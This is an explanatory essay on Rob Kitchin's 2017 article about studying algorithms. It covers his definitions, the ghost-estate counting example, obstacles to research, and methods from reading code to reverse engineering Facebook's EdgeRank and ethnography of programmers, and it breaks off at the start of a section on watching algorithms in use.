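# Rob Kitchin's "Thinking critically about and researching algorithms" (2017)

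## The article and its account of what an algorithm is

*Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2017) is an article by the geographer Rob Kitchin about what algorithms are and how social scientists can study them. By the usual definition, an algorithm is a set of defined steps that turns an input into an output, such as a procedure for putting names in alphabetical order. All software consists of algorithms in this sense, including the programs that rank search results, sort loan applicants and profile airline passengers. Kitchin argues that nobody can understand these algorithms without also considering the people, institutions, laws, money and data around them.

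Kitchin is a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland who studies the geography of digital technology. According to the Royal Geographical Society's profile *Professor Rob Kitchin*, he has written or edited 36 academic books and received the Royal Irish Academy's gold medal for the social sciences.

Kitchin (2014) released a draft under the same title on 28 October 2014, as a working paper of the Programmable City, a Maynooth research project. Kitchin then revised it for the journal *Information, Communication & Society*, which received the manuscript on 30 September 2015 and put the article online on 25 February 2016. It appeared in print in January 2017, in a special issue on the social power of algorithms edited by the sociologist David Beer. In the issue's introduction, *The social power of algorithms*, Beer (2017) warned that detaching an algorithm from the social world to analyse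 it "is likely to be a mistake", and pointed to Kitchin's article among those that explain why. The special issue later came out as a book, with Kitchin's article as its first chapter.

Kitchin makes four arguments:

- Algorithms increasingly shape social and economic life, so they need critical and empirical study.
- They are best understood as contingent, ontogenetic and performative, and as parts of wider socio-technical assemblages (terms explained below).
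- Three obstacles stand in the way of research on them.
- Researchers have several methods for getting around the obstacles, each with its own weaknesses, and should combine them. Kitchin appraises six.

Kitchin supports his first argument with a survey of other people's work on finance, border security, journalism and Wikipedia, and with bold forecasts by the writer Christopher Steiner, who expected algorithms to choose people's spouses. The survey shows how widely organisations use algorithms but does not measure how much difference the algorithms make. Kitchin's call for empirical research is partly an admission of that gap.

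### From a task to running code

Kitchin calls the step-by-step definition "somewhat of a simplification", partly because the word's meaning has changed. He follows the media scholar Shintaro Miyazaki in tracing the word to twelfth-century Spain, where translators put the arithmetic of Muḥammad ibn Mūsā al-Khwārizmī into Latin. "Algorism" then meant the written methods for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. By the mid-twentieth century, when programmers had languages such as Algol 58, "algorithm" had come to mean a series of steps by which a computer processes an input to reach a desired result.

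Kitchin explains the programmer's view with a formula that the computer scientist Robert Kowalski published in 1979, "Algorithm = Logic + Control". Logic is the statement of the problem and of what would solve it, and control is the strategy for reaching the solution, with instructions for different conditions. A programmer can make an algorithm more efficient by improving either one.

Pythagoras' theorem, which Kitchin worked through only in the draft, illustrates Kowalski's distinction between logic and control. The equation a² + b² = c² relates the sides of a right-angled triangle without specifying which side to calculate. Kitchin's short script sets a to 3 and b to 4 and calculates c as √(9 + 16), which is 5. The script only calculates c from a and b, so finding a from b and c requires a different line, a = √(c² − b²). The relation between the sides is logic, and the decision about what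 to calculate from what is control. In the published article, Kitchin is less precise about this and treats mathematical formulae as ideas that already "take the form of an algorithm", although an equation alone does not put steps in order.

Most tasks are not already expressed as an equation, and Kitchin describes two translations that turn them into a program. First, someone turns the task into pseudo-code, a set of ordered rules written for people to read. Then a programmer rewrites the pseudo-code in a programming language as source code, which another program converts into a form the machine can run.

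For the first translation, the draft includes a real example that Kitchin left out of the published article. The Irish property market collapsed after the 2008 financial crash, leaving unfinished or unoccupied housing developments, soon known as ghost estates, all over the country. Kitchin and colleagues wanted to count them from a database that recorded the occupancy and construction status of every property. No ready-made algorithm existed, so they had to decide how many houses make an estate (5, 10 or 20?) and what share of them must be vacant or under construction (10%, 20% or 50%?). In the draft, a ghost estate has 10 or more houses, with over 50% of them vacant or under construction. A program can then search the database, count the estates that qualify and, with further algorithms, plot them on a map.

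Three invented estates show how much the classification depends on those two numbers. Estate A has 12 houses, 7 of them empty (meaning vacant or under construction), which is 58%, so it counts. Estate B has 9 houses, all empty, but it does not count because it is below the minimum size. Estate C has 40 houses, and its 18 empty ones outnumber those in A and B combined, but it does not count either because they make up only 45% of the estate. Kitchin offers every threshold in the table as a possibility.

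| Rule | A: 7 of 12 empty | B: 9 of 9 empty | C: 18 of 40 empty | Ghost estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more houses, over 50% empty (the draft's rule) | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 5 or more houses, over 50% empty | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 10 or more houses, over 20% empty | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 5 or more houses, over 20% empty | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 20 or more houses, over 50% empty | no | no | no | 0 |

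The houses are the same in every row, but the answer ranges from none to three. None of the five rules is a mistake, though a programmer can still make one at the second translation. If the programmer writes "at least 50%" where the rule has "over 50%", an estate with 6 of its 12 houses empty is wrongly counted. Kitchin warns that mistranslation leads to wrong results. The choice of thresholds is a different matter, because nothing in the database shows that one choice is right.

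### Contingent, relational, ontogenetic and performative

In Kitchin's view, computer scientists and technology companies mostly present these translations as technical and harmless. He draws on *Knowing Algorithms*, a 2013 conference paper by the anthropologist Nick Seaver that later became a chapter of the handbook *DigitalSTS*. Seaver observed that computer science texts deal with how to design an algorithm and prove it efficient, but leave its applications and effects "out of frame". Kitchin's four adjectives are an attempt to include those applications and effects.

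An algorithm is contingent, meaning that it depends on circumstances, so the same one can work differently in different settings. Kitchin points to the money and data available to programmers, the standards and laws they must meet, and the hardware they write for. For example, if the ghost-estate rule is applied to a database that is two years out of date, it counts the ghost estates of two years ago.

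An algorithm is relational because its character and effects come from its connections with other things. Kitchin uses the term "socio-technical assemblage" for the hardware, data, laws, firms, money, ideas and people involved in making and using it. Counting ghost estates, for example, depends on a state that registers property, officials who record vacancies, and a crash that made people want the number.

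"Ontogenetic" means always in the making. Programmers edit, delete and restart, and show their work to others who change it again. Kitchin counts many other activities as part of making an algorithm, including cleaning data, raising finance and selling the idea.

Algorithms are performative because they make things happen as well as describe them. A program can issue a fine, block a traveller or approve a loan. In the draft, Kitchin called algorithms "engines not cameras", a phrase he borrowed from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. If a ministry paid to finish every estate on the ghost-estate list, the people in the 22 occupied houses of estate C would get nothing, and the rule would have affected what their street looks like. The people affected by an algorithm also respond to it. Kitchin mentions website owners who try to game Google's ranking, and concludes that an algorithm is partly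 what its users make of it.

These adjectives fit some algorithms much better than others. The schoolbook method of long division hardly changes any more, and a formula has no effect if nobody runs it. Kitchin partly allows for this when he writes that algorithms act on the world "through their execution as software", and that some, such as those in device firmware that nobody updates, stay fixed while their inputs and surroundings vary.

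### Can an algorithm be impartial?

Kitchin concludes that because an algorithm is one element in a broader apparatus, it "can never be understood as a technical, objective, impartial form of knowledge". He also reports, with approval, the view of critical scholars that algorithms are not objective, impartial, reliable or legitimate "except as carefully crafted fictions", a phrase he credits to the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie. In support, he argues that programmers may try to be detached but cannot fully escape their culture, their resources or the purposes of whoever pays them, and those purposes are often to make money or to steer behaviour.

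The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. An algorithm's origin does not determine whether its results are correct. The Pythagoras script gives 5 for a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 whoever wrote it and whatever they hoped to gain, and anyone can check the answer. It is especially odd to deny that any algorithm is "reliable", since Kitchin says in his introduction that algorithms can "minimise human error and bias in how a task is performed".

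One of Kitchin's own sources contains a better argument for much the same conclusion. In *Algorithm*, Culture Digitally's draft dictionary entry of June 2014, Gillespie observed that putting a list in alphabetical order has a single answer that anyone can certify, whereas the algorithms of public concern usually choose among many possible results, none of them certifiably correct. Their designers aim instead for some level of satisfaction, measured for instance by the share of users who click on the top results. Many such algorithms are also "trained" on known data, which somebody has to vouch for first. People must use judgement in these cases because there is no independent standard to replace it, and they would have to do so even if the designers were not influenced by their culture or by whoever pays them.

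The ghost-estate count falls between the two kinds. The program is impartial in one ordinary sense, because it applies the same test to every estate regardless of who built it. It can also be correct, in that it finds all and only the estates that meet the rule. But running the program cannot justify the rule, and a minister who called the total an objective count of Ireland's ghost estates would be presenting a choice as a finding. Kitchin's "never" is therefore too strong for the algorithm but about right for the claims people make with it. He does better when he follows the legal scholar Frank Pasquale and says that computation "often" deepens existing ways of sorting people and treating them differently. Research could confirm or refute that claim by studying individual credit scorers and search engines.

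Kitchin grants that an algorithm exists independently of any program that carries it out, "in theory at least", and quotes the philosopher Andrew Goffey, who described an algorithm in *Algorithm* (2008) as an abstraction that does not depend on a particular programming language or machine. Hill, a computer scientist who has tried to define the term, likewise separates an algorithm from any written expression of it. There is good reason to hold this view, because if two teams write the ghost-estate rule in different languages, people want to say that both programs use the same algorithm, and that requires the programs to have something in common. Kitchin needs the view too, since an algorithm can change from one version to the next only if both are versions of the same thing.

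An algorithm that is independent of any programming language still depends on people. Even on Hill's abstract definition, an algorithm accomplishes a given purpose under given conditions, and someone has to supply the purpose. Goffey wrote only that computer scientists work with algorithms "as if" they were purely formal, and argued that the formal view leaves too much out. An algorithm is of little use without data, and someone must first turn things and actions into information, sometimes with something as simple as a form on a web page. Goffey also thought critics were wrong to simply oppose abstraction. His position is more moderate than Kitchin's "never" and holds up better, because the formal description is accurate but covers little of what happens when a firm or a government uses the algorithm.

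Kitchin comes close to this position later in the article. He writes that researchers are mostly interested in how algorithmic systems work, not in single algorithms, "many of which are quite benign and procedural". An algorithmic system is many algorithms working together, with the data and people that keep them running. Seaver, from whom he takes the idea, described such systems as "massive, networked ones with hundreds of hands reaching into them". This concession resolves much of the disagreement with computer science. A textbook author who calls a sorting procedure neutral and a sociologist who says a credit-scoring operation is not can both be right, because they are using one word for two things. Gillespie makes this point in *Keyword* (2016), the finished version of his dictionary entry, where he says that algorithms are often quite simple for software engineers, while the wider public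 uses the word for something unattainably complex. Kitchin's four adjectives describe systems well, and he might have avoided some trouble by applying them to systems from the start.

### Three obstacles to research

The first obstacle is access, because companies and state agencies write much of the most important code in private and release it only in a form that people cannot read. Kitchin finds this unsurprising, since an algorithm may give a firm its edge over competitors, and revealing how it works would make it easier to game. Even researchers who offer to sign a non-disclosure agreement may be refused access. Open-source projects are easier to study because they publish their code, but they seldom include the proprietary systems that the public has most reason to hold to account.

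Access would not be enough, because algorithmic systems are heterogeneous and embedded in wider systems. Kitchin draws largely on Seaver for this part of the argument. Programmers combine hundreds of algorithms, some written for the purpose and others taken from shared libraries, and many people with different goals revise the result over the years. Teams may work in different countries, and some see only the small piece outsourced to them. Kitchin thinks it unlikely that any one programmer understands the whole of a large system. For example, a researcher given access to a credit rating agency might learn the formula it uses to assess and sort people, the principles behind the formula, and something of how staff built the system and how it works in practice, but would still not have a full view of the system's reasoning or the choices that went into it.

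How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. The formula and a set of records could perhaps show whether the agency marks people down for living in a certain district, without the researcher tracing every borrowed library. To learn why the agency came to use districts at all, the researcher would need the history, which nobody may remember. Kitchin put the hopeful side more plainly in the draft than in print, writing that it is "all but impossible" to know such a system fully, but quite possible to understand some of its logic and to criticise how it works.

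The remaining obstacle is that algorithms change and their behaviour depends on context. Firms constantly patch and extend their code. Kitchin suggests that Google or Facebook might have dozens of versions of an algorithm running at once, so a user could meet a different one five seconds later. Some programs rewrite their own rules as they learn, some include an element of chance, and many respond to the person using them, as tests on Facebook and Google had indicated. A study of one version on one day is therefore a snapshot. Kitchin proposes comparing several cases, or repeating an experiment on the same algorithm under different conditions. A company or a court could decide to grant access, but a researcher with a complete copy of the code would still face the other two obstacles.

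Kitchin's draft listed four obstacles, one more than the published article. The extra one was that algorithms are often "out of control", meaning that they have unexpected effects and spread in unplanned ways. Kitchin moved most of this into the obstacle of change and context, where it fits well enough because a system that changes with its surroundings is likely to have unexpected effects. His other cuts are harder to like. He removed both worked examples, a diagram of the assemblage around an algorithm, and a long passage on what a society loses when it treats every task as something to compute. Kitchin still says in the published article that translating a task into rules involves judgement, but without the ghost estates example he doesn't show anyone doing it.

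Kitchin also cut a disagreement that appears in the draft. The draft quotes Nick Montfort and colleagues, who wrote a book about a one-line computer program and hold that "the working of code is knowable". They argue that a program makes a computer behave as it does for a reason, and that a patient reader can find the reason. Kitchin contrasted their view with Seaver's and sided with Seaver. The two positions conflict less than the draft implies, because Montfort and his co-authors had one line to explain, while Seaver was thinking of systems with hundreds of contributors. Each line in such a system may have a reason that somebody could find, but nobody has the time or knowledge to find them all.

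## Reading code, writing code and testing outputs

The first three approaches Kitchin appraises suit different degrees of access. Researchers can read the code if they have it, or feed the system inputs and study the outputs if they don't. They can also write an algorithm themselves and document the process, which needs nobody's permission.

### Reading code

The most direct way to read code is to take one version apart, working through the documentation, the source code and the programmers' comments to find the rules that turn input into output. Researchers can also compare successive versions, for instance on the code-sharing site GitHub, to see how programmers rethought a problem as technology or regulations changed. Or they can write the same task in several languages and run it on different machines. Kitchin illustrates only this last form with a worked study, a book by ten authors about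 one line of code. In fact the book contains some of all three. Montfort, Baudoin and colleagues (2013), in *10 PRINT CHR$(205.5+RND(1)); : GOTO 10*, examined a program for the Commodore 64, a popular home computer of the 1980s. The title of the book is the whole program:

`10 PRINT CHR$(205.5+RND(1)); : GOTO 10`

The one-line program `10 PRINT CHR$(205.5+RND(1)); : GOTO 10` fills the screen with a maze by printing one of two diagonal lines at random, again and again, until somebody stops it. `RND(1)` supplies a random number between 0 and 1, so the sum in the brackets falls between 205.5 and 206.5. The computer drops the fraction and prints character 205 or 206, which are the two diagonals. Half of the range lies below 206, so both are equally likely. When Montfort and colleagues changed 205.5 to 205.25, three-quarters of the range lay below 206, so the computer printed the first diagonal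 three times out of four and the maze turned into long corridors running the same way.

Comparing versions worked less well for learning what programmers were thinking, because it can show exactly what changed but leaves the reason to guesswork unless somebody wrote it down. The magazine *RUN* printed a version with the line number 8 in place of 10. This saves one byte of memory, because `GOTO 8` is a character shorter than `GOTO 10`, and changes nothing on the screen. Montfort and colleagues also point out that an 8 on its side is the sign for infinity, which would suit a program that never ends. Any single digit would have saved the same byte, so saving memory does not explain why the programmer chose 8, but nothing in the line shows that the programmer was thinking of infinity.

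Comparing machines was more productive. The Apple II has to use slashes in place of the diagonals, and these are numbers 47 and 92 in its character table. Because they are not adjacent, the program needs a longer formula to choose between them. The slashes also stop short of the edges of their cells, so the maze's walls never meet. On another rival, the TRS-80 Color Computer, `RND(1)` always returns 1, so a program that relied on it would print the same character forever. Montfort and colleagues corrected this, but the gaps between characters were so wide that no maze appeared.

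In the draft, Kitchin concluded from these trials that hardware and software make "subtle differences" to the results of essentially the same algorithm. That understates what happened on the Color Computer, where the maze disappeared. He is right that every machine followed the same rule, which was to pick one of two marks at random, print it and repeat. This gives some support to the view that an algorithm exists independently of any programming language. But the maze, which was the reason people ran the program, also depended on a character table and a screen, which are not part of the rule.

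Kitchin sees three drawbacks to reading code. First, much of it is what the programmers Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder called a "Big Ball of Mud", a sprawling, patched-up program that even its makers struggle to follow. Second, the reader has to be an expert in both programming and the field the program serves, and few social scientists are. Third, close attention to code tends to separate an algorithm from its users and the institutions around it.

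The 10 PRINT study largely avoids these problems, but only because ten authors wrote some 300 pages about a single 38-character line of code. The line is too short to sprawl, the authors could pool their expertise, and whole chapters cover the code's context, including the history of mazes, the uses of randomness and the design of the Commodore 64. Such close study would be far harder for Google's internet services, which relied on more than two billion lines of code by 2015.

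Montfort and colleagues nevertheless believe that, with enough time and effort, a researcher could use their method to explain "any line of code from any program" just as thoroughly. For the large systems Seaver had in mind, the method's usefulness in practice depends on whether a researcher can find the important lines without understanding the rest.

An example in the 10 PRINT book suggests that this is sometimes possible. Montfort and colleagues say that understanding redlining, which is financial discrimination against the residents of certain areas, might require looking at the code a bank uses to approve mortgages. A reader might find a single rule that deducts points for living in a certain district. Seaver's doubts are much more serious if there is no such rule and the district loses out through the combined effect of a property valuation, an income threshold and an address database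 that different teams added in different years. Each part could then have an innocent explanation, and reading them one at a time would miss the problem. Nobody can tell in advance whether the discrimination comes from a single rule or from a combination of parts.

### Writing code and observing oneself

The second approach is auto-ethnography, in which researchers record and analyse their own practice. They turn a task into pseudo-code or a working program and note their false starts, their choices and outside pressures such as regulations, money and the expected users. Kitchin's main example is a 2011 discussion paper by Malte Ziewitz, a scholar of science and technology, about devising an algorithm to direct a walk through a city.

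Ziewitz published a later version in 2017 as *A Not Quite Random Walk*. It won a prize from the American Sociological Association's section on ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. According to the prize announcement, ASA EMCA's *2020 EMCA Best Paper Award* (2020), Ziewitz and a companion walked around Oxford, using simple rules to choose which way to go at each intersection. The rules did not cover everything they encountered, so they had to modify the algorithm to keep it workable. Rules that looked neutral led to ethical dilemmas. The algorithm also removed the walkers' need to discuss what each of them wanted to do, and with it an opportunity to do so.

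Kitchin takes from the earlier paper the point that the task keeps changing while people work on an algorithm for it. For example, if the rule is to take every second turning on the left and the walkers come to the private drive of a college, they have to decide whether the drive counts as a turning. If they walk past without counting it, they have added "public roads only" to the rule, although they would probably say that they had just applied it. The final list of rules might include those three words but not the discussion at the gate, so someone who read only the list would not know that there had been a choice. The advantage of this approach over reading finished code is that it reveals such choices.

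Ziewitz's walk is weaker evidence about software because the people who wrote the rules also carried them out. They could stop at the gate and reinterpret an instruction. A computer runs whatever instruction it has, so a programmer must either foresee the drive or learn of it later from a complaint. The study therefore shows a good deal about how people make and follow rules, but not what happens when the rule's author is absent and nobody on the spot has the authority to change it.

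One of the two worries Kitchin himself raises is that it is difficult to observe oneself. Researchers may lack critical distance, they may work differently because they are taking notes, and they cannot report what they do unconsciously. A programmer who has to justify every threshold in a diary might choose the one that is easiest to defend. Dated copies of each version would help check the diary, and a companion could dispute the account of a particular decision, but neither would reveal unconscious habits. Ellen Ullman's *Close to the Machine* (1997), his other example, looks back on how her work as a software developer changed over her career. A retrospective account interferes less with the work but relies more on memory.

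His other worry is that researchers generally want to study code that affects people's lives, and a walking route hardly does. He suggests contributing to an open-source project whose code ends up in products that others use, or openly joining a commercial project as a programmer under a non-disclosure agreement. The open-source option looks better, because a non-disclosure agreement could stop researchers from publishing what they learned at the company.

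Oddly, Kitchin did not connect this approach to the ghost-estate count in his draft, although he and his colleagues had chosen the count's thresholds and its result mattered more to the public than a walking route.

### Testing what comes out

When the code is secret, researchers can try reverse engineering, which means inferring how a system works from its inputs and outputs. The best way is to choose the inputs, change one thing at a time and compare the results. Kitchin mentions that the *Wall Street Journal* tested online prices this way. It gave shopping sites invented user profiles through proxy servers, which make a visitor seem to be somewhere else, to see whether prices varied between users and places. Kitchin's two academic examples were less controlled than he implies.

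One of them concerns Facebook, which in 2011 offered each user two lists of friends' activity, a selection called Top News and a chronological list called Most Recent. EdgeRank, the algorithm behind Top News, scored each interaction with a post, such as a like or comment, by multiplying three numbers: the viewer's closeness to the person who made it ("affinity"), the importance of that type of interaction ("weight") and how recent it was ("time decay"). In *Want to be on the top?*, Bucher (2012) took this formula from an account published in 2010 by the technology journalist Jason Kincaid, rather than working it out by testing, and set out to see how much the algorithm left out.

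For two months, in March and April 2011, Bucher compared the Top News and Most Recent lists on her own Facebook profile a couple of times a week. This was simpler than the method Kitchin's summary suggests, in which researchers posted things to see where EdgeRank would place them. She took screenshots of Top News, found the oldest story in it, and counted by hand the posts in Most Recent back to the same time. On one day in April there were 45 stories in Top News and 280 in Most Recent, a ratio of 16%. Some of the 45 were not in Most Recent because Facebook had composed them from friends' interactions ("X commented on Y's photo"), so she lowered her estimate to 12%. These composed stories made up a third of her Top News on average, and at that rate the figure would be nearer 11%. Posts less than three hours old had a 40 to 50% chance of appearing in Top News.

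The count is good evidence that Facebook hid most of her friends' posts from the default page, and it may understate how many. In February 2011 Facebook had changed the default setting of Most Recent, without notifying users, so that it showed only posts from the friends and pages they interacted with most. If that setting was on, the 280 posts were only some of her friends' posts.

Bucher also concluded that EdgeRank favoured posts with likes and comments, but her evidence for this is weaker. In a sample of 42 stories from Top News, only three posts by friends had no interaction. But another 11 stories came from pages she had liked, and none of those had more than one like. So a third of the sample, 14 stories, appeared in Top News with at most one like. The figures also cover only the posts that EdgeRank selected. If nearly all her friends' posts attracted a like or two, a random selection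 would have produced much the same figures. And people can only like what they see, as she notes, so some posts may have received likes because they appeared in Top News, rather than the other way round.

She also acknowledged that her percentages might not hold for anyone else, because she had only one profile and Top News changed with how often she visited the site. She recommended repeating the study with many profiles, which would help separate the algorithm's effects from those of her own habits but would be slow by hand.

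The other academic example is *Algorithming the Algorithm* (2014), for which Mahnke and Uprichard typed the same words into Google in Denmark and in Britain and compared autocomplete's suggestions for finishing the query. Kitchin correctly says in one place that it examined autocomplete, but in another he says that it shows how researchers might study PageRank, which ranks web pages largely by the number and standing of the pages that link to them. Autocomplete's suggestions appear before Google has ranked any pages for the query, so they don't show how PageRank works.

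Google's suggestions for the query "Can machines think?" overlapped in Denmark and Britain but were not the same. The suggestions also changed between two searches 11 minutes apart, yet a gap of two days made no visible difference. Mahnke and Uprichard noticed that Google tended to offer fewer suggestions in Britain, and wondered whether the cause was Google or their own search histories. Their design cannot settle this, because the country and the person searching changed together. Since the list can also change within minutes, a single difference between Denmark and Britain might be ordinary variation. A proper test would involve repeating the query many times in both countries, at the same moments and from new accounts, and checking whether the lists differ more between countries than within them.

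Mahnke and Uprichard's experiment supports only the modest claim that the same words can bring up different suggestions. It would be unfair to call it a failure, though, since they wanted to encourage people to play with autocomplete and use it creatively.

Researchers can run larger and better-controlled tests with bots, programs that pose as users and can run far more searches than a person. But Seaver pointed out that many companies try to detect and block bots because they know people want to work out and exploit their algorithms. It would be worse if a site recognised a bot and showed it something real customers never see, because the researcher would notice a block but might not notice that the results were misleading.

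Even a perfect test usually doesn't reveal the rule, because very different programs can produce the same output. Montfort and colleagues wrote a version of their Commodore 64 program that puts diagonals straight into screen memory at random positions, using the numbers 77 and 78 in place of 205 and 206. Someone watching the screen fill up could tell it apart from the original, but someone with only a photograph of a full screen would have great difficulty. The versions numbered 8 and 10 can't be told apart even by watching. Similarly, if Facebook had halved every affinity score and doubled every weight in EdgeRank, each product would have stayed the same, and so would the order of the posts. Researchers who saw only the order therefore couldn't have recovered the actual numbers.

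A more common difficulty is that several rules fit the results so far. An online shop might charge €18 for a lamp in some postcodes and €20 in others, and a test might find the lower price wherever a rival has a store nearby. The shop may be matching its rival's price. But rival stores are mostly in cities, so it may instead be giving city customers a discount because delivery there is cheaper. A researcher can separate these explanations by checking the price in a village with a rival store. If the lamp costs €18 there, cheaper delivery probably isn't the reason for the discount. A third explanation could always fit both results, which is why Kitchin, following the journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos, says that reverse engineering usually gives only "fuzzy glimpses" of how an algorithm works.

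Testing outputs reveals only part of how an algorithm works, but that is enough for some purposes. If a test shows that a shop charges villagers €2 more than city residents for the same lamp, the villagers have grounds to complain whichever rule is responsible, and nobody has to read the code. The test cannot show whether the shop's managers meant to charge villagers more, never considered them, or knew and did not mind. The source code might not show this either, because it might contain only a price and a distance, so somebody would have to ask the managers.

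## Studying programmers, institutions and users

Kitchin's remaining approaches concern people more than programs. Researchers can interview or join the programmers, investigate the institutions around an algorithm, or watch what happens when people use it.

### Questioning and joining programmers

Kitchin argues that reading code and testing outputs yield "little more than conjecture" about what the designers intended. Researchers can interview the designers about how they defined the task, why they chose one technology over another, what they argued about with clients, and when the project changed direction. Ethnographers spend a long time with the team, either watching the programmers or writing code alongside them.

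The journalist Scott Rosenberg followed the makers of Chandler, a program for organising calendars, email and to-do lists, from January 2003 to December 2005. According to the online *Endnotes* to his book *Dreaming in Code*, he took every scene at their office from his own observation or from interviews. The team had planned to finish in a year, but Rosenberg reported in the book that there was still no release in sight after five. In *Interview with Scott Rosenberg about Dreaming in Code* (Lovink, 2008), he said that Chandler had started as a far more ambitious way of organising and sharing information, and that the calendar emerged when the team had to scale back. Someone who read only the finished code might not discover this change of plan.

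Kitchin describes Rosenberg's book as a study of "one company's attempt" to make a product, but the project, Chandler, was open source and run by a foundation. It was paid for by Mitch Kapor, the creator of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet. *Talented Eccentrics* (2007), a review in Harvard Magazine, objected that Chandler was not a normal programming project, since it began with little design specification and had no discernible budget. Rosenberg agreed that it was unusual, though he doubted that any open-source project is typical. Kitchin's other example was also open source, so neither book shows whether an ethnographer could gain access to a firm that guards its code.

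Yuri Takhteyev studied programmers in Rio de Janeiro who worked with Lua, a programming language invented at a university there. He had access that researchers usually lack, including an office, meetings, mailing lists and the team's code. Yet he recalled in an interview, CASTAC's *Coding Places* (2014), that he felt he was seeing only "traces of work". After he wrote his own Lua program for running wikis (websites that their readers can edit), other people's code began to make practical sense to him. The programmers also began to discuss practical problems with him, instead of offering the general, theoretical descriptions they thought a scholar would want.

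An interviewer who never writes code may collect only theoretical descriptions. Joining in has drawbacks too. Takhteyev suspected that he was already "caught in the logic of the project" when it struck him as strange that nobody had written a wiki in Lua. His programming also brought him close only to the university-educated developers. He knew those with less schooling through observation and interviews, so he could say more about their vocabulary than about how they wrote code.

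Kitchin complains that neither Rosenberg nor Takhteyev explains the algorithms themselves in any detail. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, Takhteyev's main finding is that people write software all over the world, but a few places, above all the San Francisco Bay Area, keep substantial control over it. That helps to explain why a language made in Brazil has English commands, but not how any program written in it reaches a result. It is a little unfair to blame either author for this, since Rosenberg wanted to show how hard programmers' work is and Takhteyev wanted to understand globalisation. But a researcher who wants to know why a lender's software rejects applicants has to connect an argument in a meeting to a rule in the program, and neither book shows how to do that.

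For *Solutions and frictions in civic hacking* (2016, in print 2018), Perng and Kitchin followed volunteers building MyQ.ie, a web application to predict waiting times at Dublin's immigration office. Applicants queued there from early morning, and some found after waiting that the day's quota for their kind of visa had run out. From February 2014 to May 2015, while Kitchin was drafting his 2017 article, the researchers attended the volunteers' monthly meetings, joined in the discussions and followed the work online between meetings.

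The volunteers had no data from the office, so they started with photographs of queue tickets that people had posted on social media. Each ticket showed its number, the time of issue and how many people were waiting. Suppose a ticket issued three hours after opening is number 91, and 30 people are still ahead of its holder. Staff have dealt with 60 people, or 20 an hour, so the holder can expect to wait an hour and a half. The estimate will be wrong if the next 30 cases are unusually complicated, and the volunteers had too few photographs to tell how much the pace varied.

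To get more data, the volunteers made an online form where people could type in their ticket details. Typed numbers are easier to fake than photographs, so the volunteers built a spreadsheet that scored each entry for quality. It checked, for example, whether the ticket dated from opening hours and whether it came late enough in the day to reveal the pace. Someone who saw only the spreadsheet could work out what these checks did, but Perng and Kitchin could also explain why the volunteers needed them.

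They also recorded a disagreement that does not appear in the code. When a police officer came to a meeting, the volunteers told him the application would save the police work because fewer people would come to ask for information. He replied that community police want people to come and talk to them. The volunteers then discussed tapping the ticket machine or pointing a camera at the office's number display, but the camera raised privacy concerns and two public bodies controlled the building. The volunteers resorted to asking the public for ticket numbers, although they were far from convinced this was the best method.

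Perng and Kitchin's study provides what Kitchin found missing in Rosenberg and Takhteyev, but the algorithm was small enough to fit in a spreadsheet and the team welcomed visitors. They do not report how accurate the predictions were or whether anyone spent less time in the queue.

### Investigating the whole assemblage

Kitchin's fifth approach examines the full socio-technical assemblage, meaning everything and everyone involved in making and using an algorithm. He wants researchers to ask why people hand a task to a computer in the first place. Besides interviews and observation, he would have them draw on company documents, promotional material, procurement tenders, laws and technical standards, visits to trade fairs, biographies of key people and histories of projects. A tender, for instance, can show what a government department asked for before any programmer started work.

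Kitchin supports this with a comparison from Geiger's *Bots, bespoke code, and the materiality of software platforms* (2014), a study of the automated programs, or bots, that help to run Wikipedia. Geiger points out that a legal system is more than the text of its laws. Kitchin explains that someone who read only the text would miss the debate that led to the law, the courts, the police who enforce it and the way lawyers do business.

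Reading a system's official code can leave a researcher unaware of much of how the system works. Someone who studied only Wikipedia's official code, for example, would badly misunderstand how the encyclopedia polices its articles. The software that runs the site has about 600,000 lines of code, and anyone can install a copy. Geiger estimates that volunteers and others have written more than six million further lines that run alongside it. A fresh copy looks like Wikipedia but lacks even the "citation needed" tag. It also lacks the bots that find and undo vandalism, many of which run on computers that do not belong to Wikipedia.

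Kitchin admits that gaining access to so many sources and connecting what they contain is "no easy task", but thinks it is manageable as a large case study, especially for a team. He does not say where the team should stop. His assemblages include systems of thought and forms of political economy, and nobody could study all of that for even one program, so in practice researchers need a narrower question to decide what to leave out.

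Kitchin and three colleagues have since tried the approach on the computer systems that Irish authorities use to handle planning applications and monitor building work (Kitchin, Davret and colleagues, 2024, *Assemblage theory, data systems and data ecosystems*). In the summer of 2023, they interviewed 29 officials, some of whom demonstrated their software as they talked. The researchers also read the user manuals and listed every item of data that five of the systems record.

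The history of Ireland's national register of building work shows what such research can add to a reading of code. Ireland introduced the register in 2014, after a property boom had left thousands of buildings with poor construction or inadequate fire safety. A minister, Alan Kelly, later let people building a single house or an extension opt out of recording data in it, to spare them the cost, and the plans for the software came to include an "opt out module". A programmer reading the code could find the module, but would need the political history to know why it was there.

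The researchers also found that nobody was in charge of the planning systems as a whole, and that most of the officials did not know the full extent of their own organisation's work with data. This fits Kitchin's earlier suggestion that no single programmer is likely to understand a large system, although the officials mostly used and managed software rather than writing it.

*The digital turn in planning* (Kayanan, Mutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fieldwork to examine how well the systems work together. Ireland's 31 local authorities use three programs to process applications. These require staff to fill in 65, 40 and 21 fields, and the required fields differ between programs. A development receives a new reference number when it moves from planning to construction, which makes it hard to follow. Some authorities send their monthly figures to the national statistics office as screenshots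 or on paper, and six of the office's staff spend up to a month making the data consistent.

Kayanan and colleagues nevertheless judge the systems "good enough", because authorities do process applications, hear appeals and monitor construction. The evidence supports their claim that the work gets done. Their definition also includes whether the public finds the decisions fair, and the evidence for that is weaker because all 29 interviewees were public officials. The agency that commissioned the research also produces the most widely used of the three programs. It preferred the researchers not to record the interviews, so that officials would speak freely. As a result, nobody can check the researchers' notes against a recording.

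Kitchin's complaint about Rosenberg and Takhteyev also applies to much of this work. The planning papers describe forms, workflows and data exchanges in detail but explain few calculations. That may be reasonable for systems that mainly keep records, where officials make the decisions.

### Watching algorithms in use

Most Irish authorities use the same planning program, but they can arrange its workflow differently. Kayanan and colleagues also found that some staff enter everything relevant about an application while others fill in little more than the compulsory fields, so the software's design does not fully determine how complete the records are.

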